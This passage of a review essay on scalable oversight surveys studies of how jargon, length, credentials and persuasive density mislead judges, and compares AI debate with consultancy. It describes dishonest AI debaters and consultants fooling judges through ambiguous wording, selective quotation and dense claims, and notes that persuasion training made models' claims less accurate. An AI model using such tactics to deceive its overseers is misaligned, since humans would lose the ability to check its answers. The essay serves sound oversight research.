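| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

(The last four columns show changes from the version without jargon. The three changes of 0.10 or less are not statistically significant.)

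Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and even then they scored about 3.5, below the minimal explanations in plain words. Judges who see both a real explanation and a circular one filled with jargon should therefore usually prefer the real one, but they are at greater risk of being misled when they see only the circular one.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Participants reported fewer gaps when jargon was added, and this accounted for more than half of the rise in satisfaction. Made-up words such as "dryholysis" also raised satisfaction, so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms. Jargon made the writers of complete explanations seem more expert too, but without raising satisfaction, so respect for the writer isn't enough to explain the effect. The effect also appeared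 in an experiment with 1,012 people that presented the explanations as social media posts.

People also thought they could explain a phenomenon better after reading a circular explanation with jargon than after reading one without it. When they tried, 78% of a subsample's explanations contained none of the jargon, and other readers did not rate these reliably higher than explanations by people who had seen only plain words. An oversight judge with the same misplaced confidence would approve an argument while believing they understood it. All of these participants were laypeople, so the experiments don't show how specialists would react to jargon from their own field.

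### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 Americans online with a master's degree or doctorate and asked them to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records. He added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

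| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The overall advantage is about 0.22 standard deviations, similar to the average for neuroscience. Sixteen people are too few to draw conclusions about medicine, but chance alone would not easily produce a difference this large between the scientists and the humanities and social science group.

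Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so the equation impressed even the group that should have known their subjects best. The people who resisted it came from fields that use mathematics. Having read more research didn't help. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

Eriksson didn't test whether mathematical training caused the difference, and other differences between the groups could explain it. But the neuroscience experiments are also consistent with the idea that training helps, since neuroscientists were best at resisting irrelevant neuroscience. When an AI system supports a claim about economics with a page of statistics, the judge's knowledge of statistics may matter more than their knowledge of economics.

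### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin and two colleagues reported that they had sent an actor, as "Dr. Fox", to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The actor knew nothing about the subject but looked distinguished and had an impressive invented biography. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes the lecture as a mixture of double talk, contradictions, false logic and irrelevant jokes. The 55 listeners, in three audiences, were social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators. They described the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

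According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the researchers wanted to show that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned something, even when the content is meaningless. The experiment doesn't show which features impressed the audience, because the lecture combined charm, credentials and a mathematical title, and no group heard a serious lecture for comparison. The listeners were highly educated, but not in game theory, the lecture's subject, so the result is weak evidence about specialists.

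A follow-up study varied delivery and content separately. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Discover, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-question test on it. Students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more content when the delivery was dull, but their ratings did not depend on content when it was lively. A high rating for a lively lecture is therefore weak evidence of how much it covered. Students did score better on the test after lively lectures, so an expressive lecturer can help people learn.

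In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original recording to new groups of students, who again rated the lecture well. The students enjoyed it but didn't believe they had learned from it. Peer and Babad therefore reject the usual moral of the story, because the original questionnaire had largely measured enjoyment. Designers of rating forms for AI answers can make the same mistake if they ask whether an answer was clear and engaging, then treat the replies as judgments of whether it was right.

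### Famous names and credentials

Readers who trust an author may forgive, or even admire, passages they can't follow. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber argues that readers of intellectual gurus often judge a passage to be profound when they have failed to understand it. They assume that a great thinker's obscure passage has a point, and they take its difficulty as a sign of depth. Sperber adds that the effect can escalate in a group, because each admirer's praise gives the others another reason to assume that the text is worth admiring. His article is theoretical and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

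Older evidence suggests that prestige influences even specialists. Eriksson cites work by Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci, who in 1982 resubmitted published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, with invented authors and institutions. The reviewers rejected most of the articles that nobody recognised. The missing prestige may not have caused this, because the journals rejected most submissions and might have rejected the same articles under famous names.

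An expert witness's credentials swayed the mock jurors in *The Message or the Messenger* much less than how satisfying they found the testimony. Across three studies, the witness's education, experience and gender hardly affected that satisfaction, which was the strongest predictor of the verdict in the first study and the only significant one in the other two. In the third study, the researchers made the explanation more satisfying without materially changing its content, and jurors then credited the witness with more expertise. Good presentation can evidently make a source seem more authoritative, which matters for AI systems because their answers rarely come with a distinguished author.

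### When difficulty puts readers off

Obscure writing doesn't always impress readers. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, notes that most undergraduates admit to using complicated words to seem intelligent. In his first three experiments, the more complex the wording was, the less intelligent readers thought the author was. He traced this to the effort of reading. When readers could blame the effort on something obvious and unrelated to the author, they stopped holding it against the author and even overcorrected in the author's favor.

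Jargon can also make people stop engaging with a text. *Don't dumb it down* reviews experiments in which technical terms signalled to readers that a text would be hard work. Readers became more likely to disregard and resist the information, even when the text defined the terms.

Armstrong found the opposite among management professors reading about their own field. He took the conclusions of four published papers and made them easier to read by cutting unnecessary words, choosing simpler ones and splitting long sentences. He also wrote harder versions of two of them. Thirty-two professors, most of whom had refereed for journals, rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7, and they rated it lower when they read the easy versions. For the two passages with three versions, the average ratings from easiest to hardest were 3.2, 3.9 and 3.6 for one and 3.7, 4.3 and 4.1 for the other, so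 the original wording scored highest both times. With so few professors and passages, this is modest evidence that experts can be prejudiced against plain writing. It doesn't show that they are impressed by nonsense, because the papers had real content.

Difficult material plays different roles in these studies, which explains much of the conflict between their findings. Oppenheimer made the wording of existing texts more complicated, which made them harder to read with no benefit to the reader. Cruz and Lombrozo's complete explanations likewise became less satisfying when jargon replaced plain words. Eriksson's equation didn't make the rest of the abstract harder to read, and readers could skip it and still count it in the paper's favour. In a circular explanation, readers have already noticed a gap, and jargon gives them something to fill it with.

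The effect of jargon also depends on what readers expect. In *How Experts’ Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums Affects Perceived Information Credibility*, laypeople read a medical expert's posts. They found heavy jargon more credible in a forum for professionals and less credible in a forum that gave advice to the public. They also thought an expert who used little jargon was less competent but had more integrity and goodwill. So judges might give the same plain answer a low score if we ask whether its author knows the subject and a high score if we ask whether its author is trustworthy.

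Difficult writing is therefore most likely to impress readers who expect specialist writing, can't check it and are judging the quality of the work. Readers are most likely to be put off if they expected to understand the text and blame the writer when they don't. No experiment has varied all these conditions together. Non-expert judges of advanced AI research mostly belong to the first group. Asking them whether they could follow each step, as well as how good the argument was, would show where they failed to understand it, which their overall ratings can hide.

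### Length, tone and density in AI text

AI systems let people produce long, confident and detailed text with almost no effort, so these features matter more than they did when a person had to write every word. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

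This is the same preference for length that Weisberg and colleagues found in judgements of satisfaction, here affecting judgements of correctness. It raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so it is a response bias if every answer is long. If a model writes more when it is wrong, or if only one of two competing answers is padded, the preference also makes judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

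Tone can mislead people in a similar way, but it can also help them. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A confident tone is useful to a judge only if the model sounds less confident when it is less sure.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examines the density of factual claims. In three experiments, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both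 methods increased persuasion more than tailoring messages to the individual did. They worked largely by getting the models to supply more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

Political questions usually have no agreed correct answer, so a change of mind in these experiments isn't necessarily a mistake. A dense argument isn't empty either, because each claim supports the conclusion if it is true. Density therefore differs from a stray equation or an unexplained term, and a judge would be wrong to ignore it.

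A reader can rarely check every claim in an argument. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. An argument with three claims then has a 27% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and an argument with ten has a 65% chance. If the model also becomes less careful as it adds claims, so that each of the ten has only an 80% chance of being true, the chance of at least one falsehood rises to 89%. A judge who finds the longer argument more convincing may be right about the conclusion, but has more errors to find and less time for each claim.

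## Choosing a format when the judge cannot see the evidence

A judge who cannot check every claim in an argument can get help from an opposing debater who has a reason to find the false ones. Researchers have mostly tested this idea under information asymmetry, where the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. In an important early set of trials, however, the debaters' main advantage over the judge was expertise.

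### Physics debates at OpenAI

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI staged debates about problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

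The team first planned to show transcripts to many Mechanical Turk workers, but worried that even well-screened workers would rush. It switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team gave up on statistical comparisons and ran quick, mostly internal trials, so it reported recurring failures rather than accuracy rates. Those failures suggest that recruiting judges carefully cannot make up for a bad format.

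Dishonest debaters often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections were still unanswered. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way, so that every claim was true but the conclusion was wrong.

The team therefore made the debates more structured. Both debaters write a short argument at the same time, then object to parts of each other's. Each later round deals with a single disputed objection from the round before, until the dispute is very narrow. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so the judge never has to weigh two long arguments.

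This exposed a problem with ambiguous wording. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't, because the air has stopped displacing any. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning that made that step true.

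The honest debater had 250 characters to explain this to someone who didn't know the physics, and often failed. Judges couldn't simply punish ambiguity either, because honest debaters also have to be vague in so little space.

### Cross-examination

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made an earlier statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to whichever step is now under attack.

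In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to an overflowing tub. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the answers vary when the honest debater repeats the question, the judge can see the contradiction. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

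Developers can copy an AI system at any point in a debate, but debates between humans need a substitute for copying. One option is to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer is surprising. Another, which the researchers had not yet tried, is to bring in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but reported no measured gain in accuracy.

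Cross-examination doesn't help if neither debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes once played both sides in a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was sure that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes could not find the mistake in an opposing argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure.

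Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them false, and each round of debate halves the part in dispute. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is will reach it in ten rounds, but one who has to guess which half contains it each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. If the honest debater misses the flaw, a judge who takes that as evidence that there is none will side with the wrong debater.

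### Short debates about a story the judge can skim

The OpenAI team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Researchers at New York University developed a similar idea using QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A debater who has read the story knows far more than a judge who hasn't, and the questions have agreed answers.

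In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers argued for right and wrong answers to almost 1,500 questions. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short reading test. They had 90 seconds with each story and saw either the story by itself, the story with quotations the writers had selected, or the story with both the quotations and the writers' arguments.

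On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. Judges who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, although the arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

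Workers who were more accurate in one condition tended to be more accurate in the others, with correlations between .15 and .43. Practice raised accuracy by about four percentage points between a worker's first ten tasks and last ten, but workers who spent longer on each task did no better.

The arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They also chose their judges more carefully. They hired 32 of 144 applicants, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes for each decision. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically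 significant, so better judges and a second turn were not enough to make debate useful.

Judges could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile only when a judge was less than 60% sure, and some judges avoided it because they disliked seeming indecisive. Parrish and colleagues then raised the threshold to 75% and assured judges that they wouldn't lose the job for abstaining often. Among judges who saw the full debate, abstentions rose from 7.1% to 22.0%, wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, and right answers fell from 72.2% to 64.7%. Right and wrong answers fell by about the same amount, as we would expect if the judges had only been guessing on the questions they now skipped.

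### Longer debates about a hidden story

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) saw only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story. They could comment and ask questions after each round, and they decided when to end the debate.

The 19 participants took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They completed 413 sessions, including 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies. The rest used GPT-4, then one of the strongest AI models, as the debater or consultant.

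Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

They scored each judge by the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1. Saying 90% scores −0.15 if the judge is right and −3.32 if the judge is wrong, before any charge for extra rounds. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and leaving.

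Accuracy alone does not measure this harm from misplaced confidence. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael makes good calibration one of the goals of debate, so that judges can avoid serious mistakes. The average gap between judges' final confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

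### Which judges did well, and what went wrong

The best two judges got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half got at least 90% right. Some of this was luck. If every judge had the same 84% chance of being right, someone who judged eight debates (about the average) would have a perfect record a quarter of the time.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how much judges differ in each format. They estimated that a judge one standard deviation below average would be right in about 79% of human debates, compared with about 90% for a judge one standard deviation above average. With an AI consultant, the range widens to about 52% and 97%. These estimates come from few people and sessions, and the model assumes that judges vary at least as much in the other formats as in human debates. Still, they suggest that the choice of judge matters most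 when one person questions one AI system.

The researchers then looked for the causes of the roughly 25 wrong verdicts in each human format. Many verdicts had more than one cause.

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
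| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

Inattention and haste caused more of the mistakes than rhetoric did, even though many of the debaters had competitive experience. In 8% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the judge changed their mind and stopped immediately, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind, a rule that is easy to adopt.

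Nobody told these judges to punish lies heavily, but they usually voted against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This worked most of the time, but it failed when a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied, or when the honest debater had misread the story. Barnes and colleagues had told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. Under that rule, any exposed falsehood decides the debate, which is risky when honest debaters make mistakes.

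The participants found out the correct answer after every session and later met to discuss what had gone wrong. They learned to ask consultants for the text around a quotation. They also learned to describe the story that would support the other answer and ask for evidence against that story. They warned each other not to trust a consultant just for being responsive. But the researchers didn't measure how much any of this improved accuracy.

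### Why verified quotations help

In these debates, software marked exact quotes from the story, so judges could check part of an argument without trusting the debater. One debate was about why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold weapons to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, not that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favoured any disturbance near the United States. The judge knew the quotation was genuine and at first gave the dishonest debater's answer a 70% probability. But a genuine quotation can mislead if the debater leaves out what happens next. The honest debater, who had read the whole story, quoted later passages in which Pashkov left the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and officials found it. The judge noticed that these events came after the sale and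 that the dishonest debater had not disputed them, and finished 99% sure of the right answer. Another judge, who heard only a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, got the same question wrong.

Verification guarantees that the quoted evidence exists, and the opponent supplies evidence that a one-sided account would leave out. If the opponent has read the same text and still can't answer a point, the judge can learn from that too. The judge only has to decide what the quotations imply. Without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to know.

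Quotations are not enough without an opponent, because a consultant can quote a great deal and still leave out the passage that matters. Human consultants quoted more new text per round than two human debaters combined (402 characters against 362) and revealed more of the story in total (5.8% against 3.5%), but their judges did worse than the judges of debates.

The judge can also misread a genuine quotation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates how often a check lets a false claim through from how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Using software to match a quotation's words removes nearly all the human error from that step, but software can't determine whether Pashkov meant what he said.

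### AI debaters and persuasive advisers

GPT-4 was a poor debater in the 2023 experiment. It repeated quotations it had already used, and judges were about as accurate with AI debate (78%) as with AI consultancy (80%). They were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), probably because it lied badly. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Since later models argue much better than GPT-4 did, the good results with AI consultancy are weak evidence that relying on one adviser is safe.

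In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters and the same kind of hidden story. They trained 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. In the test phase, these judges gave 953 verdicts on transcripts of up to 900 words. Across the whole project, the judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts, an average of over nine minutes each.

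Judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the answers, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers. This makes judging easier to organise, because people can read finished transcripts whenever it suits them.

These judges were underconfident in debates. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. If overall accuracy was 88%, they were right on about 77% of the rest. Those less confident verdicts would be good candidates for a second opinion.

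| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | Comparison format | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 crowdworkers | All of it, for 90 seconds | 73% (story and quotations) | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 75% (story and quotations) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 students and researchers | Quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
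| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 21 selected annotators | Quotations only | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

The judges, questions and comparison formats all differed from row to row, so the last column doesn't show that longer debates add 12 to 16 points. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is better supported, because it appeared in two experiments that each drew the judges for both formats from a single pool. But none of those judges were unprepared members of the public, and the judges whom arguments didn't help were untrained crowdworkers.

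Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI debaters were by having one model write several drafts of an argument and a second model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts. In the human results from the year before, when skilled people argued in place of GPT-4, accuracy also rose in debate, from 78% to 84%, and fell in consultancy, from 80% to 74%, although neither change was statistically significant.

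More recent evidence also suggests that truth doesn't reliably win when people hear only one side. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked with AI models that argued for true or false answers. Arguments for true and false answers were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answer, as will usually be the case for an oversight judge who can't see the evidence. Truth had a smaller advantage with AI persuaders than with human ones, and that advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

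### How much the rebuttals matter

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the two sides answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated the effects of these two differences by adding "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser sees the other's case. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. If a full debate is impractical, asking for the best case for each answer may bring much of the benefit.

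The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, an AI model that the researchers had trained further on human verdicts from the two previous experiments. Before that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time, which shows a strong bias towards accepting the consultant's answer.

The rebuttals did matter once the researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to win debates. This training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training the model to persuade the judge as a consultant brought no such improvement, even when the judge read a case for each side.

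### When nothing is hidden

All the gains so far come from questions that judges could do little more than guess at alone. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Any genuine quotation is likely to help someone who knows that little.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested other kinds of questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker AI models in place of human judges. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When nothing was hidden, as in mathematics and logic problems, debate had mixed results compared with judges answering on their own. A judge who can see the whole problem may already do fairly well, and a debate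 then adds a persuasive case for the wrong answer as well as help in finding the right one.

Debate can therefore beat consultancy and still not be worth holding. Anyone choosing a format should also test how well the same judges do with no arguments. Carro and colleagues report a related warning from Kenton's team that hidden texts and verified quotations limit how fully these experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. A stronger AI system may reason better than its judge as well as having read more, and a quotation can't make up for the difference in reasoning.

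These mixed results came from AI judges of 2024 and may not hold for people or newer models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps weak judges who can see both the problem and the proposed answer.

Whether debate can help also depends on the kind of evidence available. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need something the judge can verify, such as trusted sources, experimental data or simulator output. Some of what a model knows comes from patterns across its training data, so there is no single passage to quote. Michael and colleagues saw few of the long arguments with untraceable flaws that had troubled OpenAI, but their debaters could usually settle a dispute by quoting a few sentences from a short story. A dishonest debater would have many more places to hide a mistake in a large body of research.

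## Choosing a format when the judge already holds a view

The judges in the hidden-text debates had little reason to favour either answer beforehand. Michael and colleagues caution that they therefore did not test debate on judges with strong opinions, and that it might work differently on political or ethical questions. People who judge real AI systems often have opinions about the subject and nearly always have one about the AI.

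Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, accept and remember evidence that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two can reinforce each other, because a judge who expects the AI to be right will tend to notice evidence that supports its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that researchers have studied both biases widely in people who work with AI, but rarely in scalable oversight.

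A format that only made judges doubt their prior opinions would help those who start out wrong and harm those who start out right, so experiments need to include both groups.

### COVID-19 and climate claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people in the United States to judge factual claims about COVID-19 or climate change. They recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs, which for COVID-19 included beliefs about the origin of the virus and whether vaccines and masks work. Some participants judged the claims in a consultancy with one AI adviser, and others in a debate between two.

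Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, depending on the subject, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. On COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics, so debate helped more when judges' general beliefs were already closer to the evidence.

The difference in gains arose mostly because mainstream judges did somewhat worse than sceptics in consultancy, where there is a single adviser, and so had more room to improve. In debates, the two groups were about equally accurate. Chance could also explain the difference. The statistical model put the ratio of the two groups' gains, measured in odds, at 1.55 (95% interval 0.87 to 2.74), where 1 would mean equal gains. The experiment is good evidence that debate helped these judges overall, but much weaker evidence that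 it helped mainstream judges more.

Rahman's team also had two AI models classify the advisers' tactics. Debaters pointed to conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for single advisers. Emotional appeals were rare in both formats. Single advisers encouraged critical thinking more often when arguing for the wrong answer (20% to 23% of claims) than for the right one (15%), so judges shouldn't take such encouragement as a sign of honesty.

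A second study replaced the human judges with AI models. AI judges with invented personas, based on the human participants' demographics and beliefs, were right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for an AI judge without a persona. This high accuracy doesn't make them a good substitute for the actual judges when testing a format. When they saw the same debates as the people they imitated, they gave the same verdict only about 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

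### Weak beliefs about unfamiliar science

Topics on which people hold strong beliefs often lack agreed answers, which makes accuracy hard to measure, so Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. They wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Each topic also had a general true belief and a general false one. For example, a person who thinks nobody has achieved controlled nuclear fusion will probably also think that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, never sustained a reaction. In fact, it sustained one that produced a record 59 megajoules.

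About half the participants began with the correct general belief. Each participant chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each. Carro and colleagues required the debater with the false statement to defend the false general belief as well, so that the two sides couldn't drift towards a vague compromise. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing they learned from one could affect their verdict on another.

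In the consultancy condition, the adviser was a single copy of the same model. In another condition, participants read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic.

| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant (p = .028). Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

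The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The standard error of the debate judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is therefore √(0.576 × 0.424 / 92), or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68%. That interval includes 50%, so the evidence that the judges improved is stronger than the evidence that they ended up better than guessing. The final gap of almost 9 points between debate and consultancy is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −6 to +24 points.

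Some of the 16-point improvement may be due to an unlucky start. If people are largely guessing, a group that happens to get 41% right the first time should get closer to 50% the second time, even if the group learns nothing from the debate. Luck may not fully explain the low start, because the false statements were designed to be plausible. Other participants, who read debates before a group discussion, started at about 50% and gained 11 points in one condition and 4 in another. The average gain across all three conditions is about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate of what a short debate does for such judges.

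In the debate and human-discussion data, judges who rated their confidence 85 or higher were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Higher confidence was therefore a sign of higher accuracy here too, although the most confident judges were still overconfident. People who were less confident before the debate also seemed to gain about 4 points more from it, but this difference was not significant.

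These results concern weakly held beliefs, and experts in each field did not check the statements, which came from the researchers. Rahman's participants had much stronger views. Debate seemed to help in both experiments, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from either how a researcher would judge a debate about the theory their career depends on.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that debate outperforms consultancy mainly in experiments where the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems choose their own answers, an arrangement researchers call open consultancy. They are usually right, so trusting them often works.

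Recchia and colleagues tested it by telling participants that the model was correct most of the time, but not always. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people know. The model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

Recchia and colleagues taught participants some ways to catch mistakes. One was to reset the conversation and ask again, because the model tended to stay consistent with its earlier errors. Participants then gave an initial probability, questioned the model freely and gave a final probability. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for both answers before the conversation.

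The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by copying its answers, which were right 75% of the time.

In the published figures, each of the 192 people faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. To reach 71% overall, people must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. In every 100 questions, then, they corrected about nine of the model's wrong answers but rejected about 13 of its right ones, which accounts for the four-point loss.

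Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand. Six people learned nothing useful and were apparently lucky. Only 40 corrections came from people exposing a contradiction or piecing together the right answer from what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

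### What both sides and extra pay added

Reading arguments for both answers made people defer less to the model. At the average rate of change, someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer would have moved to about 74% after reading both arguments, and to about 83% without them. Those who saw both arguments were also significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

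Overall accuracy was 73% with both arguments and 69% without, but the difference was not significant. Only the 69% was reliably below the model's 75%. Reading both sides seems to have kept people from doing worse than the model, but it did not make them better than it.

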